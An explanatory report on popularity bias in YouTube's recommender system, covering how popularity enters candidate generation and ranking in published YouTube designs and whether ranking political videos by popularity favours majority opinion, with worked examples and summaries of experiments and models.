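# Popularity bias in YouTube's recommendation of political content, and whether it favours majority-aligned views

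## What is popularity bias, and what would favouring the majority mean?

YouTube, Google's video-sharing service, holds far more videos than anyone could look through, so software called a recommender system, or recommender, picks out a few for each viewer. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show already popular items more than a stated baseline, such as users' own preferences, would warrant. On YouTube, the popular items are videos that many people have watched, and some of them are about politics. The question is whether favouring popular videos also means favouring the views that most people hold.

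*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes recommenders as algorithms that suggest items based on users' preferences or requests. A typical recommender estimates how likely a person is to watch each candidate video, then shows a short list of the most likely ones. It bases these estimates partly on what other people watch. For example, if viewers who watched the same cookery videos as you went on to watch a certain baking channel, you are likely to watch that channel too. It also uses the videos' subjects and language. The system has no information about a new user, a problem known as a cold start, and recommending popular items is a common stopgap.

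YouTube recommends videos in three main places. The homepage suggests videos before any is playing, so it relies on what the viewer watched earlier. The "up next" list appears beside a playing video and also depends on that video; with autoplay on, the next video starts by itself. The Shorts feed shows brief vertical videos one at a time as the viewer swipes. Search, by contrast, ranks videos that match a query the viewer types, and a news section gathers current reports from news publishers. People also reach videos through subscriptions and links on other sites, so a view is not proof that YouTube recommended the video.

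A small share of videos collects most of the views, and a great many videos collect almost none. Much of this imbalance would exist without a recommender, as Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) stress in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, a review of 123 papers. Some films and songs appeal to more people, and some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised. The recommender can add to the imbalance, because people tend to pick what is near the top of a list and the system then learns from their picks (a feedback loop). The survey describes a large field test on a North American retail site, where a recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products even more, so the overall diversity of sales fell.

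### An excess over a baseline

Klimashevskaia and colleagues found no single definition of popularity bias. Some papers use the term for any emphasis on popular items, some for the lopsided data on which recommenders train, and some for systems that recommend popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant". The last definition is the most useful for politics because it treats the bias as an excess, which requires a baseline for how often popular items should be recommended given their popularity.

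Whether a recommender shows popularity bias depends on what its suggestions are compared with. In an invented example, a platform has 100 videos, ten of them hits, and 100 viewers who each watch ten videos a week. Sixty viewers watch all ten hits, and the other forty watch five hits and five of the 90 obscure videos. Together they produce 1,000 views a week, 800 of them for hits. The recommender suggests eight hits and two obscure videos to every viewer.

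Hits make up 10% of uploads but 80% of suggestions, so they get eight times their share if uploads are the baseline. They also get 80% of views, so there is no excess when suggestions are compared with views. The recommender has passed on what the audience as a whole already chose. Calling that a bias would mean arguing that every upload deserves an equal number of suggestions, whether or not anybody wants to watch it. Someone might argue this in some settings, but it is a claim about fairness to uploaders, which a count of suggestions cannot settle.

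The result changes again when measured for each viewer. The forty people with mixed taste chose hits five times in ten but are recommended them eight times in ten, so the recommender pushes them towards popular videos. The sixty hit-watchers chose hits every time but are also recommended them eight times in ten, so it pushes them towards less popular ones. These two errors cancel exactly in the total for all hundred viewers.

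One measure that captures this is popularity lift, which Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, discuss along with several rivals. It works as follows:

popularity lift = (average popularity of the items recommended to a user − average popularity of the items in that user's history) ÷ average popularity of the items in that user's history

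In the example, a hit has 80 views and an obscure video has about 2.2 on average. The lift is positive when the recommendations are more popular than the person's own choices. It is about +0.57 for the viewers with mixed taste and −0.19 for the hit-watchers.

However, someone who alternates between hits and obscure videos might be recommended only moderately popular ones with the same average popularity. The lift would be zero, but none of the recommendations would fit the person's habits. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of popularity in a user's history with that in the recommendations. But a history is only an estimate of what a person prefers, and on a service like YouTube, earlier recommendations have probably shaped it. A recommender that had pushed a viewer towards hits for years could match that viewer's history perfectly.

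Schirmer and colleagues also sort the field's measures by what they track: the absolute popularity of recommended items, the concentration of recommendations on a few items, or the gap between a user's recommendations and that user's history. Pappalardo and colleagues treat popularity bias and concentration as much the same kind of outcome and call both "concentration". Using one term is sensible in a survey that spans shops, maps and social media, but for YouTube it blurs a useful distinction. A system that showed everybody the same brand-new video would concentrate attention to an extreme degree without favouring anything that was already popular.

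Experiments with film data have also found this push on people with unusual taste. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019) grouped the users of a film dataset by their interest in popular titles. Many of the algorithms they tested gave lists made up overwhelmingly of popular films even to users who liked niche ones. The experiments show that recommenders can behave this way, but they don't show that YouTube's does.

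Recommending popular things is not suspect in itself, either. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that newspaper bestseller lists do the same, and that including some familiar titles among the suggestions can help a user trust the rest. They criticise most papers on popularity bias for assuming harm without asking who is harmed in a given setting.

Recommendations of political videos can be compared with either supply or exposure. Supply is the set of political videos on offer, each counted once. Exposure is what viewers watch or are offered, so each video is weighted by its views or by its impressions, the number of times YouTube displayed it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 videos about a referendum argue for Yes, but the 400 No videos get 70% of the views. A recommender that split its suggestions evenly would favour No relative to supply, where No has 40%, and Yes relative to exposure, where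 Yes has 30%.

### Taste, opinion and size

Popularity is a count of viewers or views, and a large count is not necessarily a majority. "YouTube favours the majority" can mean that its recommendations follow majority taste, favour majority opinion, or favour large parties and established outlets. A study can find evidence for any one of these claims even if the other two are false.

Majority taste means the kinds of content that most viewers choose to watch, political or not. Much of it is entertainment. A recommender can end up serving majority taste without anyone intending it, because its average score depends largely on how well it pleases the largest group of users. If a viewer starts from a video about an election and, a few suggestions later, is watching a pop song with a billion views, the recommender has moved them towards majority taste without moving them towards any political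 opinion.

The majority opinion on a political question is the position that most people in a given population hold. The population has to be specified because most adults in one country may support a policy that most viewers of videos about it oppose, and YouTube's audience spans many countries. People also watch videos that anger them, so a high view count doesn't show that viewers agree. Klimashevskaia and colleagues observe that controversial and false material often attracts heavy engagement on social media, so a system tuned to engagement may show it to ever larger audiences. Such material would count as popular for the recommender even if most people disagreed with it.

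A recommender can favour the largest party or outlet without favouring the majority's views. In a country with six parties, the largest may win 30% of the vote, so a recommender that favours it favours a minority of voters. That party may also oppose what most voters want on a particular issue. Similarly, a recommender that sends viewers to a national broadcaster with millions of subscribers favours a large institution, but not necessarily any political position, since the broadcaster may interview politicians from every side.

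Real data also show that content with different partisan leanings can express the same opinion. In November 2026, Harvard researchers published the Shorenstein Center's *Tracking the Top Narratives on YouTube*, which covers shows on YouTube's list of its top 100 podcasts from late February to June of that year. They used a language model to divide transcripts of nearly 9,000 hours from 157 podcasts into segments by topic. Most of the content on the Iran war was negative on both left-leaning and right-leaning podcasts. A recommender that led someone from a left-leaning show to a right-leaning one could therefore change the partisan leaning of what that person watched without changing the position on the war it expressed.

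YouTube's category labels do not reliably separate political content from entertainment. In the same data, 22.9% of the material on politics and current events came from episodes that their creators had not placed in the "News & Politics" category. Conservative commentators tended to label their episodes "entertainment", while the top progressive ones tended to choose "news". A researcher who relied on these labels could therefore mistake a move from a progressive show to a conservative one for a move away from politics and towards majority taste. Because "majority-aligned" can refer to either taste or opinion, each use of the phrase should specify which is meant.

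### Political news on YouTube

Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults regularly get news from YouTube, up from 23% in 2020, based on a survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026. Only Facebook has a larger share, at 40%. Among YouTube users, the share rose from 32% to 41% over the same period. Roughly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans get news on YouTube, unlike on Instagram, TikTok or X. That balance makes YouTube an attractive place to look for political effects, but we can't infer from it what either group watches.

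The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives the same figure, 34%, as the average share of people using YouTube for news across 48 markets, so the United States is typical. Social media and video networks together reached 54% for news, ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own websites and apps (51%) for the first time.

Surveys about political news are less clear than those about news in general, which includes weather and sport. *YouTube Overtakes TV as Top Source of Political News, Study Finds* (Kobland, 2026) reports a Syracuse University survey of 1,001 US adults recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Asked for their most-used source of political and election news, 16.5% named YouTube, 16.1% television news and 15.7% news sites. The headline is overstated, because the 0.4-point gap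 between YouTube and television amounts to about four respondents, well within sampling error. Television and news sites combined were named nearly twice as often as YouTube. The Weidenbaum Center's *Where Americans get and trust political information*, which draws on a US survey from October 2025, puts traditional media ahead. YouTube seems to be among the leading single sources of political news for Americans, but these surveys don't establish that it has displaced the older ones.

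None of these figures separates recommended videos from those that people found through search or subscriptions. They show how many people a bias could reach, and in an audience that large, a bias of a few percentage points could matter.

Popularity also affects which videos researchers study. YouTube does not release its records of who watched what, and a random sample of all uploads would consist mostly of videos that hardly anyone has seen, so researchers often start with popular content. The Shorenstein Center used a chart; others apply a view-count filter, which admits only videos whose views pass a threshold or rank among the highest. This is reasonable for describing what large audiences encounter, but it limits what the results can show. For instance, politics and current events made up 39.5% of the running time in the podcast data. That figure is a share of hours within popular shows,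 so a three-hour episode with few viewers counts for more than a one-hour episode with many. It therefore measures neither the supply of political videos on YouTube nor viewers' exposure to them. And if videos for a small party or an unpopular cause tend to draw fewer views, a filter removes them before researchers examine any recommendations.

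## How does popularity enter YouTube's recommendations?

YouTube does not publish its recommender's code, but engineers at YouTube and Google have described in research papers what parts of the system predict and what data they learn from. The papers leave out many of the settings, and none reports results for political videos. They can therefore show where popularity may enter the system, but not how much it affects recommendations of political videos.

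The published designs share two main steps. Candidate generation cuts a catalogue of millions or billions of videos down to a few hundred that might suit the viewer. Ranking then scores them and puts the highest-scoring videos at the top. A video left out in the first step is never ranked, even if it would have scored well.

### Choosing the candidates

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system that YouTube has since changed a great deal, though later designs kept its outline. Its candidate generator was a neural network that predicted which video a person would watch next from their past watches, searches and details such as location. The network learned from records of past watches, so a video with a million viewers appeared in far more training examples than one with a thousand. This isn't an error in itself, because if 5% of people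 with a certain history go on to watch a particular video, a good prediction should reflect that.

The engineers trained the network on all watches on YouTube, including those that did not start from a recommendation, so popularity from outside YouTube can become popularity within it. If a newspaper links to a speech and thousands of people click, the recommender can quickly start recommending the speech. This was a deliberate choice, and The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of the work, quotes the engineers on the importance of "bootstrapping and propagating viral content".

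Popularity can also enter through the order in which people watch videos. Covington and Adams noticed that people exploring a genre of music often start with its best-known artists and move to smaller ones later. A model that predicts the next watch will learn this pattern and recommend the best-known artists to newcomers first. The same may happen to someone new to a political subject, though this is an inference. A viewer with no watch history probably gets whatever is popular among people of the same age in the same place. This is also an inference, based on AI Engineer's (2025) account of a talk on YouTube's recommender, which lists age, gender and location among the possible inputs.

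Two features of the 2016 design each counteract only one kind of popularity. The first is that engineers took a fixed number of training examples from each user. Suppose 90 casual viewers each watch one clip of an election debate, while ten devotees each watch 50 videos from a fringe channel. The fringe channel supplies 500 of the 590 examples if every watch counts, but only ten of 100 if each person counts once. The rule stops a small, very active group from dominating the training data. But it gives equal weight to users, not videos, so the data more closely reflects how many people watched each video. That could push recommendations towards majority taste.

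The other feature is the age of each training example. Older videos have had more time to collect watches, and the training data covered several weeks, so without this feature, the model would learn each video's average popularity over the whole period. Covington and Adams set the age to zero when the model made recommendations. In effect, the model predicts what people would watch at the end of the period, which shifts an advantage from last month's hits to today's.

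By 2019 YouTube was combining several candidate generators. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) describe one that matches the topic of the video now playing and another that counts how often people have watched a given video together with it. This counting can favour popular videos that are unrelated to the topic. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who watch a video about pension reform, 500 have also seen a hit song and 200 have seen a second video about pensions. The raw count ranks the song higher. But half of all YouTube viewers have seen the song and only 1% have seen the second pensions video, so these 1,000 people are no more likely than the average viewer to have seen the song and 20 times more likely to have seen the second video. Dividing each count by the video's overall popularity would reverse the order. Kumthekar and colleagues do not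 say whether YouTube does this.

### Candidates from a language model

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer candidate generator, which YouTube uses for both long videos and Shorts. It starts from Gemini, Google's large language model, which produces text by predicting one small piece (a token) after another. The engineers give each video a short sequence of codes, which they add to the model's vocabulary as if they were words. Videos with similar text, images and sound get similar codes. The engineers train the model first on viewers' histories and on videos' titles, descriptions and captions. They then train it to produce the codes of the next video that a viewer clicked, favouring examples in which the viewer seemed engaged or satisfied.

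Popularity can enter this design at several points. Videos with more clicks appear more often as the correct answer in the model's training, just as in 2016. The codes also depend partly on which videos people watch together, because the engineers push those videos towards similar codes. In a simplified test, this step raised the share of cases in which the model's top ten guesses included the right video from 12.6% to 14.4%. When the model makes recommendations, it keeps the most probable sequences of codes, which He and colleagues found worked better than random selection but made the results somewhat less diverse.

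Popularity may also enter through the text on which Google first trained Gemini. A model trained on a lot of text about a famous politician might predict videos about that politician more easily. The published results do not test this.

Even so, the new generator spread its recommendations more widely than the older one. He and colleagues counted how many different videos it took to make up 95% of each model's impressions. The language model's count was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13.2 times for Shorts. This is probably because the older model kept a separate entry for each video it could recommend, with room for about ten million, while the codes can point to any of billions.

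These ratios are good evidence that this part of the system relies less on a small set of popular videos. They don't show whether YouTube as a whole has a popularity bias, because the language model is one of several candidate generators and a separate ranker determines the final recommendations. They also don't measure popularity lift, so people with unusual interests could still get more popular videos than they want.

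### Ranking by predicted behaviour

It would be easy to assume that YouTube ranks videos by their views. In the 2016 system, the ranker predicted how long a person would watch a video if YouTube showed it to them. Covington and Adams trained it on impressions, giving each click a weight equal to the time watched and each impression without a click a weight of one. The model then learns roughly this quantity for each video and viewer:

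score = total watch time from clicks ÷ number of impressions without a click

Because most impressions don't lead to a click, the score is close to the average watch time per impression. For example, a sensational clip and a documentary might each be shown 1,000 times. If 50 people click the clip and watch for half a minute each, its score is 25 minutes watched ÷ 950 impressions without a click, or about 0.03 minutes. If 20 people click the documentary and watch for five minutes each, its score is 100 ÷ 980, or about 0.10 minutes. The documentary ranks higher even though it has fewer than half as many views.

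In a post titled *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube reported that views immediately dropped 20% when it first added watch time to its recommendations. This is evidence that YouTube was not simply pursuing views.

Popularity could still enter the ranking indirectly. The ranker received the candidate generator's scores as one of its inputs, so an advantage from the first step could carry over. It also kept separate information on at most a million videos, which the engineers selected by number of impressions, according to *Covington 2016*, a set of technical notes on the design. For videos that YouTube had shown less often, the ranker had to rely on other information, such as the viewer's past interest in the channel. Such personal information was among its most useful inputs. The ranker could also lower a video that it had repeatedly shown to someone who never clicked, which would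 limit how long it kept recommending a popular video to an uninterested viewer.

The 2019 ranker predicted several kinds of viewer behaviour, including clicks, watch time, likes and dismissals. Kumthekar and colleagues explain that engineers chose by hand how much each prediction should count. A political speech that supporters watch to the end and opponents dismiss could therefore rank high or low depending on how much dismissals count, but the paper does not give the weights.

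*Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) shows that YouTube still used a ranker of this general type four years later. Ranking is one of the future uses that He and colleagues list for their language model. Any account of how YouTube ranks videos in 2026 therefore rests partly on inference from papers at least three years old.

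### The feedback loop

Kumthekar and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube's recommender learns partly from clicks that its own rankings produced. They describe how to reduce the resulting biases as an open question.

An invented example shows when a small lead grows. Videos A and B argue opposite sides of a referendum and are equally appealing, so a tenth of the viewers shown either one click on it. A starts with 60 views and B with 40 because a news site happened to link to A. In each round, the recommender divides 1,000 impressions between them based only on their views in the previous round.

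The table compares two ways of dividing the impressions. Under the proportional rule, a video with 60% of the views gets 60% of the impressions. Under the steeper rule, the recommender squares the view counts first, so 60 and 40 become 3,600 and 1,600.

| Round | Proportional rule: impressions (A / B) | Proportional rule: views (A / B) | Steeper rule: impressions (A / B) | Steeper rule: views (A / B) |
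|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60 / 40 | – | 60 / 40 |
| 1 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 692 / 308 | 69 / 31 |
| 2 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 835 / 165 | 84 / 16 |
| 3 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 962 / 38 | 96 / 4 |

The proportional rule preserves A's lucky early lead but doesn't increase it. The steeper rule turns a lead of 60 to 40 into one of 96 to 4 in three rounds, though nobody's taste or opinion has changed. A rule gentler than proportional would have shrunk the lead. A feedback loop therefore doesn't guarantee that popular videos keep gaining.

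YouTube has not published how steeply a video's impressions rise with its predicted appeal. The rise is probably fairly steep in a ranked list, because a slightly higher score can move a video to the top. Kumthekar and colleagues found that the click rate fell steadily from the first position to the ninth, although part of that fall is because better recommendations are placed higher.

The strength of the loop also depends on what the model predicts. By the third round A has far more views than B, but each still gets about one click for every ten impressions. A ranker that predicts clicks per impression would score them equally, and A's lead would stop growing. A candidate generator that predicts the next watch would still favour A, because it learns from 96 watches of A and four of B. Judging by the published designs, the loop should be stronger in candidate generation than in ranking, but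 no published experiment on YouTube has tested this.

Kumthekar and colleagues tried to remove one part of the loop, the extra clicks a video gets merely for being near the top, which they call position bias. They added a small side network that learned how much a video's position affected clicks on each kind of device. The main network could then learn how much viewers wanted the video, and the system ignored position when it made recommendations. In a live test on YouTube, this raised a measure of engagement by 0.24%. The method can't make up for the clicks a video missed because YouTube never showed it.

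### The sampling correction

In *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019) developed a formula for a YouTube candidate generator that scores how well a video suits a viewer. The formula favours popular videos, even though it subtracts a term that grows with popularity and so looks like a direct penalty on them.

To train such a model, engineers need to compare the video a person watched with videos the person did not watch. Comparing it with the whole catalogue would take too long. Instead, they process the training examples in batches and use the videos that other people in the same batch watched as the wrong answers. A popular video turns up in many batches, so it serves as a wrong answer very often, and the model learns to score it too low. The correction is:

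corrected score = s(x, y) − log p(y)

Here s(x, y) is the model's score for viewer x and video y, and p(y) is the probability that this sampling puts video y in a batch. The engineers use the corrected score only in training, and the system uses s(x, y) alone when it makes recommendations.

Suppose a hit makes up 10% of all watches in the training data and a niche video makes up 0.1%. Among viewers with a certain history, 12% watch the hit next and 1% watch the niche video. Without the correction, the model's scores would reflect how much more likely these viewers are to watch each video than viewers overall. The niche video would rank first because these viewers are ten times as likely to watch it, compared with 1.2 times for the hit.

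The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so subtracting it raises the score. The correction adds about 2.3 to the hit's score in training and about 6.9 to the niche video's. To fit the same data after these additions, the model must learn a higher underlying score for the hit. With enough data, the underlying scores reflect the plain probabilities, 12% and 1%, so the hit ranks first.

The correction therefore removes an accidental penalty on popular videos. It counters popularity only in that it keeps sampling frequency from distorting the scores. It does not remove the effect of a video's popularity among similar viewers, or any advantage the video owes to past recommendations. Which score is better depends on the purpose, since the corrected score better predicts what the person will watch next, while the uncorrected one does more to identify what is distinctive about their taste.

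### Authority and borderline content

YouTube also changes recommendations for reasons other than predicted behaviour. YouTube (2019) announced in January of that year that it would begin to reduce recommendations of borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. The same post described two earlier changes that bear on popularity. The company had shifted its focus from views to viewers' satisfaction, measured partly with surveys, and had begun drawing recommendations from a wider set of topics. More than 200 million different videos appeared among homepage recommendations on any given day, though this count doesn't measure how evenly the impressions were spread among them.

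In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, YouTube said it had made more than 30 changes since January 2019 to reduce recommendations of borderline material. Firstpost's *YouTube announces 70 percent decline in watch time of 'borderline content'* (2019) reported the company's claim that US watch time of this material fell 70% among people who did not subscribe to the channels concerned. The figure suggests a substantial intervention, but YouTube itself decides which videos count as borderline, and the percentage does not show how much people watched them before the changes.

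The policy also promotes certain sources. On its current, undated policy page, *Authoritative news and information*, YouTube says that popularity is normally one of the signals that decide what appears in search, but that authoritativeness is key for news and information. For subjects that include news and politics, its machine learning systems "prioritize information from authoritative sources". The detailed passage concerns search, so it is weaker evidence about the homepage and the "up next" list. However, Firstpost reported in 2019 that YouTube was also trying to promote trustworthy sources in its recommendations.

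According to its help page on news, YouTube chooses outlets for features such as its Breaking News shelf using signals that may include a source's quality and its coverage of recent events. Channels must also follow the site's rules. YouTube does not publish a score for each channel, and the engineering papers do not explain where a judgement about a source's authority enters the system. It could affect which videos become candidates, how they rank, or a separate adjustment afterwards.

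This policy could lead YouTube to recommend established news organisations more often than their share of uploads or views would suggest, even if popularity had no influence. These organisations also tend to have large audiences, so popularity and the policy often favour the same videos. They conflict when a popular video comes from a source that YouTube does not treat as authoritative. For example, if an independent commentator's video on a new budget has two million views and a public broadcaster's report has 30,000, ranking by popularity alone would favour the commentator, while ranking by the policy alone would favour the broadcaster.

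## Would ranking by popularity favour the majority's opinion?

There is a simple argument that ranking YouTube's political videos purely by popularity would favour majority opinion. Suppose 60% of viewers support a new tax and 40% oppose it. If people mostly choose videos they agree with, videos in favour of the tax will get more views. The recommender will then rank them higher, and more people will click on them because they are near the top, which will extend their lead.

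Experiments support two steps of this argument. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues asked 432 US participants to choose among ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five positions from far left to far right. People preferred their own position, but not overwhelmingly. Centrists chose centrist articles about 40% of the time, and people at either extreme chose their own side's most partisan articles about 30% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

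An article's position in a list also affects how often people click on it. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, put ten political articles in random order and found that the top one got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. They also displayed random numbers of likes and shares beside the articles, and the article with the most likes got 21% of clicks while the one with the fewest got 7.2%. YouTube shows view counts beside its videos, so popularity might influence viewers even where it doesn't affect the ranking.

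The argument also assumes that both sides have a similar number of videos, that their supporters engage with videos to a similar degree, and that everybody sees the same ranking. If any of these is false, ranking by popularity may not favour the majority and can even favour the minority.

### When the majority has more videos

Imagine ten videos about the tax and an audience in which 60% prefer side A and 40% prefer side B. In both camps, 30% of viewers click on whatever ranks first, and the other 70% pick a random video from their own side. So 42% of all viewers choose among the A videos and 28% among the B videos. At first, the recommender shows each viewer the videos in a different random order, but after a while it begins to rank them by clicks.

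| | Five A videos, five B videos | Nine A videos, one B video |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from supporters on each A video | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Clicks from supporters on each B video | 5.6% | 28% |
| Side of the top video | A | B |
| A's final share of clicks | 72% | 42% |
| B's final share of clicks | 28% | 58% |

If A and B have five videos each, an A video ranks first and gets the 30% of clicks that go to whatever is first, so A ends with 42 + 30 = 72% of clicks. If there are nine A videos and one B video, A's supporters spread their clicks over nine videos while B's supporters all click on the same video. The B video then ranks first, and B ends with 28 + 30 = 58% of clicks, even though most viewers prefer A.

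The side with more supporters per video leads. In this example, B leads whenever A has more than six of the ten videos, because A's share of the videos is then larger than its share of the viewers.

B's win also depends on how A's supporters choose videos. If more than two-thirds of them chose the same one, perhaps from a famous broadcaster, it would beat B's. A would also regain the lead if its supporters watched, on average, more than six of their side's nine videos instead of one. The effect is therefore probably weaker on YouTube, where people can watch several videos about the same subject, than on a search engine, where they may want a single answer.

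*The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) identified this effect in a more general model. Each step up the list multiplies an item's chance of a click by a constant β greater than one. The items fall into two classes. Some people prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest go by rank alone. Germano and colleagues proved that, in a list of M items, a class will eventually get more than half of all clicks if it has fewer than M ÷ (1 + β) items. If β is 1.22, for instance, that means nine or fewer out of 20.

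The proof assumes that the two classes have the same number of fans and that enough people choose by rank alone, so it doesn't cover a contest between a majority and a minority. In simulations of unequal groups, Germano and colleagues found that a class got more clicks when it had few items than when it had many, even if seven times as many people preferred the other class. This compares a class with itself under different conditions, so it doesn't mean that the less popular class got most of the clicks.

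The researchers also ran an experiment with 786 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants said whether they were cat people or dog people, then picked one photo from a list of 20 photos of cats and dogs. The list started with the dogs at the bottom. For half of the groups of participants, the most-clicked photos moved to the top as people clicked. For the other groups, the order stayed the same.

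| Number of dog photos (out of 20) | Dog photos' share of clicks in a fixed order | Dog photos' share of clicks when ranked by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

When popularity determined the order, three dog photos together got 71% of the clicks, while 17 got 53%. In the fixed order, 17 dog photos did better than three. The 76% for eight photos breaks the trend, and Germano and colleagues attribute this exception to the unusually large number of dog people who happened to be in that group.

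However, 55% of the participants were dog people and only 30% were cat people, so the scarce photos that did so well were also the majority's favourites. The experiment is evidence that scarcity helps, but not that it can get a minority's favourites most of the clicks. The closest test of that was the popularity-ranked list with three cat photos and 17 dog photos. Cat people made up 35% of that group, and cat photos got 47% of the clicks, compared with the 54% the model had predicted. This result is weak evidence either way, because the cat photos had the advantage of starting at the top and each list ran only once, with about 100 people.

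*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) found a similar effect in a model of people looking up a factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each website gives one of two answers. Readers care whether a site agrees with their hunch and whether it gives the mainstream answer, the one on most sites. They are also more likely to choose a site that earlier readers chose often, because it ranks higher.

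Suppose there are 20 sites, and 55% of readers have a hunch that the mainstream answer is right. All readers know which answer is mainstream, and they give that knowledge twice as much weight as their own hunch. If the sites appeared in random order, the dissenting answer would get about 15% of visits, however many sites gave it. If the sites appeared in order of popularity, the model's equations imply that a single dissenting site would end up with about 39% of visits. Two dissenting sites would get 29% between them, three would get 15%, and four would eventually get none.

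Ranking by popularity can therefore amplify a minority view that appears on one or two sites and suppress the same view if it appears on four. Even when only one site carries the minority view, that site doesn't overtake the mainstream, because it can attract only the 45% of readers whose hunch it matches. The effect disappears if readers ignore rank, or if they care only about their hunch or only about the mainstream answer.

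### When early luck decides

The tax example started with a random order. With nine A videos and one B video, an A video that started on top would have stayed there, changing the outcome. It would have got 30% of all clicks from people who choose whatever is first and another 4.7% from A's supporters, which is more than the B video's 28%. With five videos each, a B video that started on top would also have stayed there, so the minority would have won without the advantage of having fewer videos.

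Early luck has this effect in the example because so many viewers click on the top video and ignore the rest of the ranking. In Germano and Sobbrio's model, the initial ranking affects the long-run result only if readers respond more than proportionally to differences in rank.

Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, studied the same problem by simulating choices among 1,000 items. Each choice depended on either popularity or quality. They defined quality as an item's chance of selection when people can't see how popular it is, so it measures appeal, not accuracy. The chosen items had an average quality of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 when every choice depended on quality, but only 0.5, no better than picking at random, when every choice depended on popularity.

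Combining popularity with quality did better than using quality alone only when users paid moderate attention to the top of the list, with about 13% of the popularity-based choices going to the first item. In that case, the best result came from using popularity for about 30% of choices. If users looked further down the list, popularity only made the results worse. If they hardly looked beyond the top, with 60% or more of the popularity-based choices going to the first item, the ranking tended to settle too soon on items that had become popular early by chance.

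Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, also found that popularity could help or harm. In their model, users can recognise the best item only within a random subset. The most popular items were exactly the best ones if users made a small effort to identify the best item in their subset and the platform used popularity wisely in its ranking.

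These results apply to majority opinion only if viewers choose political videos because they agree with them. If viewers choose videos because the presenter is funny, a ranking that perfectly reflected appeal would favour funny presenters, whatever their politics.

### When the minority is more engaged

YouTube's published rankers predict watch time and other behaviour as well as clicks, so the smaller side could do better if its members were more engaged. If 60 supporters of the tax watch for four minutes each and 40 opponents watch for seven minutes each, the opponents have the larger total, 280 minutes to 240. To have a larger total, a 40% minority needs to be more than 1.5 times as engaged per person as the majority, and a 20% minority more than four times as engaged.

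In the experiment with 432 participants, D'Ignazi and colleagues asked people whether they would like or share the article they had chosen. About 50% of those on the far left and 47% of those on the far right said they would, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. People at the extremes were therefore roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as likely to say so. A difference at the top of that range would be enough for a 40% minority to produce more likes and shares than the majority, but not for a 20% minority. People may behave differently when watching videos than when telling researchers what they would do with an article.

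In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) modelled social media where people with extreme views engage more than moderates do. They found that giving more weight to likes and shares increased engagement but, because of this difference, also increased misinformation and polarisation.

An extreme view can also be the majority view. If most people in a country strongly support a policy and its opponents are lukewarm, rewarding engagement would add to the majority's advantage. To predict who benefits, we need to know how engaged each side is on that issue. The type of engagement matters too. YouTube's 2016 candidate generator uses a fixed number of training examples per user. This limits what a small group can gain by watching a huge number of videos, but not what it can gain in the ranking by watching each video for longer.

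### When each group has its own ranking

Now suppose that the recommender ranks the tax videos separately for each side's supporters, using only that group's clicks. A's supporters see an A video first and B's supporters see a B video first. The 30% who click on whatever is first now split 60 to 40, like everyone else, so A gets 60% of all clicks and B gets 40%, whether the videos are divided five to five or nine to one. Full personalisation therefore removes both the majority's advantage and the advantage of having fewer videos from the total.

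Partial personalisation can be enough to change what the minority sees. If each side has five videos, B's supporters will see a B video first as long as the recommender gives a click from the other group less than two-thirds the weight of a click from their own.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested personalisation in a second experiment with 1,534 participants, whose choices changed the order in which later participants saw the articles. One version ranked articles for everyone by clicks alone. The other ranked them separately for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, and counted a click as 101 clicks if the person also liked or shared the article. In the shared ranking, far-right articles had an average position of 7.7 out of ten and far-left articles 6.0. In the separate rankings, far-right articles rose to 3.2 for right-leaning participants and far-left articles to 4.1 for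 left-leaning ones.

The experiment introduced personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations that varied them separately, personalisation had the larger effect on the gap between the two sides' choices.

Centrist articles came out on top in the shared ranking, with an average rank of 2.4, although the participants in the earlier experiment tended towards the ends of the spectrum. Each political position had the same number of articles, and every click counted equally. Perhaps people on both sides were willing to choose a centrist article but less willing to choose one from the opposite side. When there are more than two positions, ranking by popularity may favour a compromise that many people can accept over the view that the largest group holds.

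Many recommenders personalise their suggestions with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of similar people. People with unusual tastes have fewer close matches and are often less active, so they tend to get worse recommendations. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this mainstream bias. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) distinguishes it from popularity bias because it concerns which users a recommender serves badly, not which items it recommends too often.

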